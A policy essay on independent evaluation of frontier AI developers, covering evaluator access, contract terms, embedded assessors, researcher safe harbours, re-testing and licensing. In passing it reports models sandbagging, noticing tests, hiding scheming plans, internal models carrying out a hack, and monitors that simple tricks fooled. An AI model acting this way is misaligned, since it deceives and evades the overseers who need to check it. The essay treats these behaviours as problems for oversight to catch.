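Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses 40 of the 50 hacking tasks in the earlier example, it can't score above 20%, however good it is at hacking. Evaluators of cyber and biological risks therefore tested versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging.

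Even an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may start too late. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which early in one stage of training mentioned in 2% of cases that it might be in a test, and later did so in over 20%. Signs of scheming can also appear during training and then disappear because the model learns to describe its plans innocently. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face hack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this work, but it is right about the timing.

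Documents are most useful where repeating the developer's work would cost too much. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders could have repeated this training, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

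Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A rival could learn a lot from a training method, and a thief could copy the weights. Documents can also end up in court. A US judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and cases like that give a developer's lawyers reason to be wary when an evaluator asks for incident reports.

Bringing evaluators into the developer's office can reduce some of these risks, because remote access means sending login details over the internet. Other fields have detailed rules that a developer could copy. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices and may not take copies away.

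Evaluators who test a model through the developer's interface reveal their test questions to the developer, which could then train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on questions Google never saw. Google could keep parts of its code hidden, and the hardware produced proof of which software was running. AVERI and Google still had to trust some things they couldn't verify, and AVERI depended on Google for part of the set-up. If the method works at scale, a regulator could keep a common test secret from developers for much longer.

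### What evaluators obtained in 2026

Evaluators got much deeper access in 2026 than before, but each arrangement covered only a small part of a company:

- **METR at Anthropic, March.** Besides the labelling flaw, METR found that the monitors missed the helper agents that other agents start, and that simple tricks reliably fooled them. Its account doesn't mention testing whether staff acted on the alarms.
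- **METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August.** They investigated the Hugging Face hack using about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.
- **Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November.** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
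- **Transluce at OpenAI, from December.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists six weeks' access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to selected alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- **METR at OpenAI, first phase.** METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run.
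- **Goodfire at OpenAI.** Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

OpenAI's programme focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Good reports from all four assessors would therefore reveal little about, for example, whether a released model helps people make weapons.

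### Contract terms that decide independence

An evaluator can have excellent access and still be barred from publishing what it found. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required the evaluator to get written approval before publishing its work. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were both confidential, so an evaluator would have needed permission even to criticize the terms publicly.

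The terms of November 2026 are much better. Apollo and Transluce can both describe the conditions they work under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter phrase could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests misses 40% of deceptive answers, OpenAI could ask it to remove the figure because it is non-public. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a time limit. Under those terms, OpenAI would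 have to show, for instance, that the figure would help an attacker.

Buck Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts it doesn't state, though he doesn't mean the term as a criticism. Readers have to take more on trust in such a report than in one that publishes its evidence, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since internal models carried out the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the full findings, and legislators could require that a regulator get them too. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.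 The state could ask for the evaluator's findings at the same time.

How much time evaluators have matters as much as editing rights. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 transcripts. An evaluator who reads 300 transcripts at random has a 26% chance of seeing any misbehaviour, while one who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. At 100 transcripts a day, reading 300 would take three days and reading 3,000 would take six weeks. The Hugging Face investigators had planned two days on site but needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the longer visit. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to publish with more questions unanswered.

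Developers also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish. OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but much less so for a finding that staff ignored a policy. Without a deadline, a developer could claim to be still fixing the problem until the report no longer mattered.

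The most dangerous term is probably a right for developers to withdraw before publication, which Charnock and colleagues mention as one way to reassure them. Suppose evaluators assess ten developers and find serious faults at four. If three of those four withdraw, the public sees seven reports, only one of them bad, and the share of developers with serious faults appears to be 14% instead of 40%. Medicine has a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many countries require researchers to register a trial before it starts. A public register of AI assessments would at least show which ones were never published.

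A developer can punish an evaluator without ending an assessment, by giving it less access in the next one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second, deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. Settling those details before the first assessment began would have removed the temptation to be lenient.

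| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed number of days | Until the evaluator has finished an agreed set of tests, up to a maximum |
| Extra access | Developer may refuse without explanation | Developer gives reasons, and the evaluator publishes what it asked for and didn't get |
| Editing | Developer must approve the report | Developer may remove listed kinds of secret, and the evaluator says whether this affects the conclusions |
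| Delay | No limit | 30 days, or 90 for a security flaw that is still open |
| Bad finding | Evaluator tells its contact at the company | Evaluator can go straight to the board, and to a regulator if the problem persists |
| Withdrawal | At any time, in private | Three months' notice with published reasons, and the evaluator may publish what it has |

Evaluators seem poorly placed to negotiate stronger terms. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter in September, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it. Transluce openly said that its access is not "employee-like". A law that set minimum terms would help small evaluators most, since they are least able to refuse a developer's offer. Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors a right to necessary materials, but a right to see evidence does little for the public if the developer controls the report.

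### Evaluators inside the company

The Forum's letter asks that embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff and direct contact with the board. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, because a company's systems change too quickly for occasional visits.

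Staff can tell an evaluator things that nobody has written down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees point out an evaluator's blind spots. She criticised OpenAI's programme because only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

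OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and get official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo needs an official statement or independent evidence before it can publish anything that staff told it. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

The rule about statements is reasonable, since an employee may be wrong and the public can hold OpenAI to a formal statement. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend. Someone who thinks a manager is hiding a problem couldn't explain it to Apollo without the company finding out first. Reading Slack would help, although Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere once evaluators can read their messages. A confidential channel to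 the evaluator that required no approval would probably reveal more about a serious problem than years of old messages.

The disadvantage of a permanent presence is that evaluators may come to see things as the company does. They work beside its staff every day and may want jobs there, as one METR evaluator did at Anthropic. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings periodically. They also note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods too. An evaluator could also move its staff to another developer every year or two, though each new team would need time to learn the systems, and the first developer might worry about its secrets leaking.

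No one has yet measured how quickly embedded evaluators lose their independence. The information gained from embedding is easier to see, because METR found real flaws within three weeks. Legislators should therefore allow embedding but not rely on it alone. The Forum's signatories also describe embedding as a complement to other kinds of oversight.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides gave different reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

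OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said, without giving details, that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that how OpenAI had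 communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which policies applied. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not describing the leak. But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest choice is to tell METR as little as possible.

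Before an assessment starts, the developer and the evaluator could publish a list of what staff may not share with the evaluator, such as customers' data and the model's weights. Staff could share anything else relevant to safety, since the evaluator would already have signed a confidentiality agreement. If the developer wanted to dismiss an employee over a conversation with an evaluator, an independent board committee could review the evidence first. If it found a breach, the committee could confirm this publicly without revealing the confidential information.

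### Researchers with no agreement

Many people who find faults in AI models have no contract with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, and their tests can look just like an attack. A researcher who sends 10,000 requests for dangerous information to see how many the model answers may lose their account to an automatic filter or get a letter from the company's lawyers.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing faults. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. This is useful, but a company that makes such a promise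 voluntarily can usually decide who acted in good faith, and a legal safe harbour alone doesn't stop it from suspending a researcher's account before the study is finished.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports on to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A researcher who tells only one developer may leave other developers' models exposed, and few researchers have the time to contact every company.

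Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that still leave someone liable for harm. Their condition that people follow established good practice works well for professional auditors. It would not suit a student who has invented a new kind of attack, because there would be no established practice to follow. A law could instead protect researchers on the condition that they don't look at other people's data, don't damage anyone's systems, keep no more dangerous output than the study needs, and give the developer time to fix a serious flaw before publishing it.

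Protecting outside researchers matters for new methods because outsiders can test an idea without a client, accreditation or an approved plan. If the idea fails, they have lost a few weeks. If it works on a public model, an embedded evaluator can try it on internal models that outsiders never see. Developers could make this easier by offering research accounts that automatic filters don't suspend. Anyone who gives a real name and a short description of their study could have one. Because a criminal might apply, these accounts should keep the ordinary safeguards, and the developer should still be able to stop someone who is clearly causing harm, provided it gives a reason and someone outside the company hears any appeal.

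## Checking the evaluators

An evaluator with good access and a strong contract can still do careless or biased work, and readers who can't see the confidential evidence will rarely notice. A supervisor has four ways to find such work and three ways to punish the evaluator responsible.

| Tool | What it finds or deters | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File inspection | Skipped tests and conclusions without evidence | A well-documented test that measured the wrong thing |
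| Back-check | False or careless results | False results outside the sample |
| Several evaluators on one model | Mistakes and leniency peculiar to one evaluator | Mistakes they all make |
| Compulsory publication | Weak methods that outsiders can spot | Whatever the report leaves out, and reports that never appear |
| Suspension or loss of licence | Serious misconduct, once someone has found it | Little use if there are too few evaluators to replace the one at fault |
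| Fines | Late reports, missing records and other small lapses | Harm far larger than the evaluator could pay for |
| Liability | Carelessness that victims' lawyers can prove | Anything that has not yet hurt someone |

### Inspecting the files

The easiest check is to read the evaluator's records. An inspector picks a finished evaluation, asks for the test logs and interview notes, and looks for the evidence behind each conclusion. This catches an evaluator that skipped a test or claimed more than its results showed. It would have been less useful in the earlier hacking example, where a model solved 16% of the tasks with ordinary tools and 30% with better ones, because the records of the first test could have been complete and accurate even though the test understated what the model could do.

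Inspectors also need evaluators to keep their records. The FRONTIER bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, would require each IVO to keep its reports and supporting materials for at least five years and show them unredacted to federal officials on request. For compliance audits, the bill requires only that the developer keep the report, so the auditor might have thrown away its working papers by the time an inspector asks for them. Under California's SB 813, poor record-keeping could be a reason to suspend an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy.

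### Repeating part of the work

A back-check repeats part of the evaluator's work, as in Gujarat. Suppose an AI evaluator issues 40 findings about a model and four of them are false. The supervisor picks some of the 40 at random for a second team to re-test. If the second team recognises every false finding it re-tests, these are the chances of catching at least one:

| Findings re-tested | If 1 of the 40 is false | If 4 of the 40 are false |
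|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 36% |
| 8 | 20% | 61% |
| 17 | 43% | 90% |

If four of 40 findings are false, re-testing eight chosen at random gives about a 61% chance of catching at least one, because the chance that all eight are sound is 36/40 × 35/39 × … × 29/33, or about 39%. If the 40 findings cost $1 million to produce, the eight re-tests would cost roughly $200,000.

The 61% chance of catching the evaluator applies to a single report. If this evaluator produced four such reports a year and the supervisor re-tested eight findings in each, its chance of getting through the year without being caught would be only about 2%.

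The supervisor can do better by re-testing the results most likely to be false. Suppose ten of the 40 results are close to a danger threshold and include all four false findings. Re-testing four of those ten gives a 93% chance of catching at least one. But if the supervisor re-tested only results near a threshold, a dishonest evaluator would learn to put its false findings elsewhere, so part of the sample should always be random.

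The supervisor should choose the sample after the evaluator has filed its report, and the second team should not know the original results. The developer has to keep the tested version of the model, because nobody can fairly repeat a test on a model that has changed.

FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary of Commerce order an assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. It doesn't require these assessments or specify who would choose the second evaluator. An Under Secretary with a small staff might never order an assessment. Congress could instead require a team chosen by the government to re-test a random fifth of each IVO's findings every year.

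### When honest evaluators disagree

A failed re-test doesn't prove that the first evaluator was careless, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model's true success rate on hacking tasks is 16%, and two honest teams each give it 50 tasks of similar difficulty. About one time in five, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more by chance. Scores may also differ because the teams used different instructions, tools or limits on answer length.

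Government AI institutes have been studying such differences in joint tests. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since changed its name and concentrated on the science of evaluation, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. It has published three joint exercises:

- In the pilot, members ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They recorded their settings so that they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
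- The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports.
- The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission.

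In the third exercise, agents passed only about 40% of the safety tests in English, according to UK AISI. The two models' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. The highest pass rates for particular combinations of model and risk were 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested models only in conversation. UK AISI warns that the datasets were small and that the two exercises used different models and topics.

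Someone who repeated a test in another language, or with an agent instead of a chatbot, could honestly report a very different result. The exercise also looked at how well "judge" models grade other models' answers. Two evaluators using different judges might grade the same answer differently.

These comparisons changed the language, model or task, so they are only indirect evidence of how much two teams would disagree about the same assignment. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for direct tests of whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

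A supervisor needs that number before it punishes anyone. Suppose a re-test of a true finding gives a different answer 10% of the time by chance. If the supervisor re-tests eight findings from an entirely honest evaluator, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one disagreement. For the evaluator with four false findings, the chance is 83%. If the supervisor punished every evaluator with a disagreement, it would punish more than half of the honest ones.

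The second team can rule out some innocent explanations by starting with the original transcripts. If it grades the same answers differently, the model's randomness can't be the cause. It can then rerun the original test, and finally try its own test. NAAIMES's July guidance has sections on tracking results and debugging evaluations, and good records of both would make these checks much easier.

The direction of the disagreements is also evidence. If they arose by chance, about half should favour the developer. Chance would make the first evaluator the more generous one in nine or more out of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time. An evaluator with that record may still be honest and have a method that is too weak, but the supervisor has good reason to read its files.

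### Giving several evaluators the same model

The supervisor can also have two evaluators test the same model from the start. If each has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, there is a 16% chance that both miss it. If they run the same public benchmark and the model has learned to recognise it, that chance could still be 40%. The second evaluator is therefore most useful if it uses a different method and doesn't see the first one's results until it has finished.

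Having a second evaluator repeat an evaluation roughly doubles the cost and takes up scarce specialists' time, so it makes most sense for results close to a danger threshold. Hiring several evaluators is not enough if they all examine different things. OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so they can do little to confirm one another's findings.

### Publication without supervision in New York City

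New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires audits and publication but the supervisor does little. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for race and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

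In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. An employer that says its managers give a tool's score no more weight than the interview doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

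For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of the audits were nearly worthless. The law allowed test data where there was too little real data, and some auditors used applicant scores generated by a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, this information was missing for more than half of the applicants. Some employers also overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

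Gerchick and colleagues could discover all this only because employers had to publish their audit results. But there was no central list of audits, and the researchers knew of no enforcement action by the city.

The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

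The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

An AI law can avoid some of these problems easily because it would cover so few developers. FRONTIER would have the Under Secretary publish a list of registered large frontier developers, so anyone could notice a missing audit report. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI would also find it difficult to quietly decide that a law doesn't apply to it, as an employer in New York can.

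The comptroller's audit was in effect a back-check of the supervisor, and AI supervisors will need one too. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are. Congress could also have the office re-examine a few assessments the Under Secretary had accepted.

### The regulator of American auditors

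American accountants used to regulate themselves and failed to stop the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), as the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts. The PCAOB is a private non-profit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Its money comes mostly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its board and approves its budget.

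The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It chose most of the audits because they looked risky and some at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

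The best-known result is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate is probably higher than it would be for all audits.

| Year of inspection | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
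| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other auditors do worse. The rate for all inspected firms was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. In 2025 it was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms. These firms have licences, detailed standards and decades of experience, so AI evaluators will probably make many mistakes too.

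It is unclear whether the fall to 8% reflects better audits. EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, and the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate would have been 14–17%.

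In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, first with the board and then with the SEC, so the inspectors may have found more problems than the final reports show. The post describes this as speculation, and the evidence that could settle it is secret by law. A supervisor of AI evaluators could avoid such doubts by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its board removed.

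BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025* reports that the fines and other payments the SEC and PCAOB imposed on auditors also fell, by 66% to $17.9 million. The PCAOB imposed almost all of its share before its chair resigned in July 2025.

The PCAOB's future is also uncertain. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. A former board member wants the SEC to absorb it within three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, warned in June that the PCAOB could become obsolete if it did not change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026).

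One of the PCAOB's methods would suit AI well. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them. It published its criticisms of one firm in March, according to the PCAOB (2026). An AI evaluator with weak security could get time to fix it before criminals read about it, though 12 months would be too long.

### An equivalent for AI

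Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for frontier AI. It would write basic standards, inspect auditors and publish analysis of the market. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat a whole audit with the same access as the first.

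To prevent capture by industry, the body would draw many of its board members from outside both AI and auditing, take money from several sources, and have public rules on conflicts of interest. To prevent capture by a government, several countries would endorse the body's standards and have the power to appoint and remove its board members.

The PCAOB's recent history is a strong argument for that last safeguard, since a single agency replaced almost its whole board. If five governments each appointed two of ten members, no single government could do that. But the United States might refuse to let foreign appointees see its developers' secrets, and it could stop recognising the body at any time.

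A levy fixed by law could fund a purely American version, so officials could not cut its budget without going back to Congress. Protecting its board members from dismissal may be harder after *Slaughter*, one of the Supreme Court decisions that worry the Federation of American Scientists.

The AI body would also have much less to inspect. The PCAOB inspected 256 Big Four audits in 2025, while there might be only ten audits of frontier developers a year. The AI body could inspect all of them, but a deficiency rate would mean little for an evaluator that had done three. Publishing what each evaluator got wrong and how serious it was would be more useful. Even in accounting, inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The Center represents audit firms, but this is a fair point.

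Creating the body would take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent watchdogs that would rate published audits and report at least quarterly. These watchdogs would not need a new law, but they could not force evaluators to hand over their files.

### Losing a licence over an unsafe model

FRONTIER's fines for breaking its verification rules apply to developers, not IVOs, so the main punishment for an IVO is losing its licence. An IVO that verifies an unsafe model is excused only if it flagged the fault and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO that did excellent work but missed a fault nobody could have foreseen would therefore still lose its licence.

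An example with invented numbers shows how this might affect an IVO. Its licence is worth $20 million, and a careful assessment costs $700,000 more than a superficial one. The chance each year that a fault it missed will come to light is 6% after a superficial assessment and 3% after a careful one. The IVO could also do a superficial assessment and add 150 speculative warnings, each with a suggested fix. This costs $100,000 and reduces the yearly chance that an unflagged fault will come to light to 2%.

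The table shows the extra cost of each choice plus the expected loss from revocation. The last column is for a different rule, under which an IVO loses its licence only if its work was careless.

| What the IVO does | Cost under FRONTIER's rule | Cost if only careless IVOs lose their licence |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial assessment | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Superficial assessment with 150 warnings | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
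| Careful assessment | $1.3 million | $0.7 million |

Under FRONTIER's rule, an IVO is by far best off writing a defensive report and worst off doing a careful assessment, because care only halves its risk of losing the licence. Under the other rule, a careful IVO does not face that risk.

FRONTIER does try to discourage defensive reports by also requiring the IVO to show that the failure was not due to any deficiency in its own work. But if one of its 150 warnings came true, the IVO could make a good case that its work had been fine. Padding a report would be less useful if IVOs had to rank their warnings and were excused only for faults they had ranked among the ten most serious.

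The rule could also make IVOs avoid the developers that most need checking. Suppose a client brings in $500,000 of profit a year. If there is a 4% chance that the IVO will lose its licence because of the client's models, the expected loss is $800,000, so the IVO should refuse the work or charge at least $300,000 more. With a safer client and a 1% chance, the expected loss would be only $200,000. The risky developer could probably afford the higher fee, but if every IVO refused the work, the developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for not having an IVO. A neutral body that assigns evaluators would solve this, provided a careful IVO didn't risk its whole business by accepting an assignment.

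To revoke licences only for careless work, a supervisor must be able to recognise it, and file inspections and back-checks serve that purpose. California's SB 813 goes some way towards limiting revocation like this. Its grounds for suspending or ending an IVO's designation concern the IVO's conduct and competence, and do not include an unsafe model.

Penalties lighter than revoking a licence would also help. Officials may hesitate to revoke one when there are only three IVOs, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. A supervisor could first make the evaluator pay for extra re-tests, bar it from taking new clients, suspend it from evaluating one kind of risk, or ban the person who signed the report. It could fine evaluators for late reports and missing records, and keep revocation for dishonesty and repeated carelessness.

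### Lawsuits and immunity

Lawsuits can uncover things a supervisor has missed, because victims' lawyers can demand an evaluator's files. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to make evaluators careful about catastrophic risks. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year and the evaluator has $10 million in assets, lawsuits would cost it at most $10,000 a year on average. It could save 70 times as much by doing a superficial assessment.

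The same threat may still drive evaluators away, since even a small chance of losing everything is frightening. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have much less money than developers or insurers, and may sensibly refuse to assess the riskiest systems.

FRONTIER deals with this by making licensed IVOs immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe. An earlier draft also had a liability shield, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", and an IVO that had followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance could not be guilty of it. Victims' lawyers could not demand any files until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case, so they would have to make a convincing claim of deliberate wrongdoing before seeing the evidence for it.

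This immunity probably makes evaluators only slightly less careful, because the threat of lawsuits was already weak. The greater loss is that courts would rarely see the files.

The shield also seems to cover only losses from a catastrophe, and not the lawsuit an honest IVO has most reason to fear, in which a developer claims that a harsh report damaged its sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues give this as an example of the legal risk auditors face. An IVO would therefore be better protected against lawsuits from victims harmed by an overly lenient report than against a lawsuit from a developer over a strict one.

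Legislators could correct this by protecting evaluators from developers' lawsuits over any finding made in good faith. Victims could still sue an evaluator for serious carelessness, and their lawyers could read its files, but damages would be capped at, for example, ten times its fee. An evaluator paid $1 million for an assessment could then lose at most $10 million, which it might be able to insure against.

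## Keeping new methods and small evaluators in the market

Accreditation, record-keeping, inspections and insurance take time that evaluators could spend testing models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do that testing full-time for frontier AI. A rule that is easy for a large firm to follow can push a small evaluator out of the market, along with any method that only that evaluator uses.

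### The shortage of people

The UK government counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy, an average of 24 people and £1.9 million per company. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market, and few of the 12,500 people can test frontier models. If "a few hundred" means 400, the number of frontier evaluators worldwide would equal about 3% of that workforce.

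The added value comes to about £81,000 per worker. Wages come out of that, so the average company can't pay much more, while leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Small assurance firms told the government that they struggle to attract and keep skilled people. Firms also train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. A small evaluator can spend a year training someone and then lose them to a developer.

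Compliance takes up a larger share of a small evaluator's time than a large one's. Suppose a new law gives every evaluator enough paperwork to occupy one person full-time. A firm of 500 loses 0.2% of its working time, while a team of five loses 20% and has to charge 25% more for each hour of testing to earn the same. If a developer then hires one of the four people still testing, the team loses a quarter of its remaining testing capacity.

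Market growth may not end the shortage of specialists. The government thinks British AI assurance could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. At today's value per worker, a market that size would need more than 230,000 people. Sue Daley of the trade association techUK expects only six-fold growth over the next decade under similar conditions, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Because these forecasts are so far apart, a legislator should plan for specialists to stay scarce.

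### Who should develop each test

Scarce specialists shouldn't build tests that someone else could build as well. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer a way to divide this work. Their scheme covers who creates a test, which may not be the organisation that later runs it. They describe four routes:

| Route | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
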